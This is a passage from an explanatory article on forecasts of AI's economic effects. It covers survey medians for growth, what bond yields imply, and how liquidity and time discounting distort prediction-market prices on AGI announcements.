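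According to the abstract of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year by 2030. Official and private forecasters typically expected 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Halperin told Roytburg that most groups expected AI to add about half a percentage point to growth. That reading is reasonable, though some respondents may have differed from the forecasters for reasons other than AI.

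They were not pessimistic about the technology. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, gives the average probability that economists assigned to different levels of AI progress by 2030:

| AI in 2030 | Probability | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 14% | Outperform all humans at many tasks and run a business as well as a competent chief executive |
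| Moderate progress | 47% | Run partly autonomous research laboratories and finish coding tasks that take a person five days |
| Slower progress | 39% | Less than either |

AI experts gave a combined 62% to rapid or moderate progress, almost the same as the economists' 61%. The accurate forecasters gave 55% and the public 59%.

Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists still gave a median forecast of only 3.5% annual growth in 2050, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. Some pointed out that businesses had taken decades to become more productive with electricity and personal computers. Others expected shortages of power and chips to hold AI back, or noted that no rich country had ever sustained double-digit growth. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

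It is hard to infer AI timelines from bond yields if investors expect AI to raise growth only modestly. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, an extra half point of growth adds half a point to real interest rates, and even growth of 3.5% instead of 2% would raise them by only about one and a half points. An investor could expect AI to outperform people at many tasks by 2030 and still accept a real yield of 3%.

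Heads of AI companies have talked about growth of 5%, 10% or more, which Halperin thinks would push real interest rates close to 10%. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) found that forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth ranged from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. If investors resemble the people in the survey, their expectations are near the bottom of that range. Halperin himself expects the next five years to be something like the dot-com boom, "but twice as fast and twice as hard".

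Karger and colleagues did not sample investors, so their survey can't show what investors as a group believe. Its medians also hide extreme forecasts, and a few very wealthy people with such forecasts could affect the bond market more than hundreds of ordinary respondents. Still, the survey offers a simpler explanation for moderate yields than any of the limits to arbitrage.

### Prediction markets on AGI

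Traders in prediction markets can bet on AI directly, so inferring a forecast from the prices doesn't require a model of saving or profits. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* lists a contract from the exchange Kalshi that pays out if any company announces it has achieved AGI. In June 2026 its prices implied a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. Prices for a similar contract covering only OpenAI, listed in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, implied a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

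Both contracts depend on what companies announce. A company could announce AGI to impress investors, or build it and call it something else. The broader contract requires a company to state explicitly that it has achieved AGI, and "AGI-like" is not enough. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's declaration of AGI in September 2026 probably didn't qualify, because he was describing OpenAI's model. Huang had earlier defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Halperin, who prefers the standard of a well-educated adult, told Roytburg that nobody had achieved AGI yet. A trader could be certain that AI will transform the economy in 2032 and still not know whether a company will claim to have achieved AGI before 2031.

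Little money is at stake either. Polymarket has a contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027, which 504 people had traded by June 2026, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. Only about $9,100 was available to trade against, so one person with a few thousand dollars could have moved the price a long way. The table compares this contract with others on Polymarket. Its figure for the Anthropic listing comes from The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026).

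| Contract | Total trading | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | $78,000 | June 2026 |
| Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of June | $1.8 million | June 2026 |
| Nvidia is the world's largest company on 30 June | $3.2 million | June 2026 |
| When Anthropic will list its shares | $6 million | October 2026 |

People were evidently willing to bet on AI companies, but preferred questions with an answer in the near future.

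The long wait also distorts the price. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, even a certain payment of $1 in four and a half years is worth only 80 cents today. They would pay at most 56 cents for a 70% chance of it, so someone who reads the price as a probability would get a figure that is too low. (The gap shrinks if the exchange pays interest on the money that traders have tied up, or if the contract can pay out early.)

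People who bet against an announcement also have to wait, which can keep a price too high. In June 2026 the contract for an announcement before 2031 cost 73 cents, and the opposite side cost 27 cents. If both sides had to wait until the deadline, buying at 73 cents would beat a 5% return only for someone who put the chance above 91%, and betting against it would do so only for someone who put the chance below 66%. Everyone in between would do better not to trade, so the price could stay at 73 cents even if the best-informed traders all thought the chance was 85%.

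Forecasters who don't bet have no money tied up, so they avoid this problem. Chow and colleagues still put less trust in sites such as Metaculus, because they lack the financial incentives that help make markets efficient. That is a good reason to prefer the Treasury market to Metaculus, but a weak reason to prefer a contract with $9,100 behind it, since reputation may well motivate people more than the chance to win a few hundred dollars.

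The track records don't settle which is better. Prediction markets have beaten opinion polls on an election and stock analysts on company earnings, but those contests were short, and neither was against people chosen for their forecasting skill. Real-money markets can also be wrong even near the deadline. After the 2020 presidential election, informed bettors made easy profits by betting that Donald Trump would not overturn the result, because his supporters kept taking the other side. The forecasters described as accurate in the growth survey were judged mostly on questions that settled within months, so their record is also a poor guide to long-range forecasts.

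Forecasts of AGI have hardly any track record to compare. The Polymarket contract expires at the end of December 2026, but one result can't show whether 5% or 15% was the more accurate probability. The growth survey will be more useful because economists, AI experts, accurate forecasters and the public all answered the same questions about 2030, and researchers will be able to score all four groups once the figures are available.

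Chow and colleagues would like to see large markets in economic growth, such as bonds whose payments rise with GDP. A contract that paid out on 30% growth would still have the problem that money would be worth little to the winners. A contract that paid out if the American economy grew by more than 5% in 2030 would largely avoid this, because such growth would make people only a few percent richer than they had expected, and a dollar would be worth nearly as much to them as it is today. The payout would also depend on measured growth rather than on company announcements.
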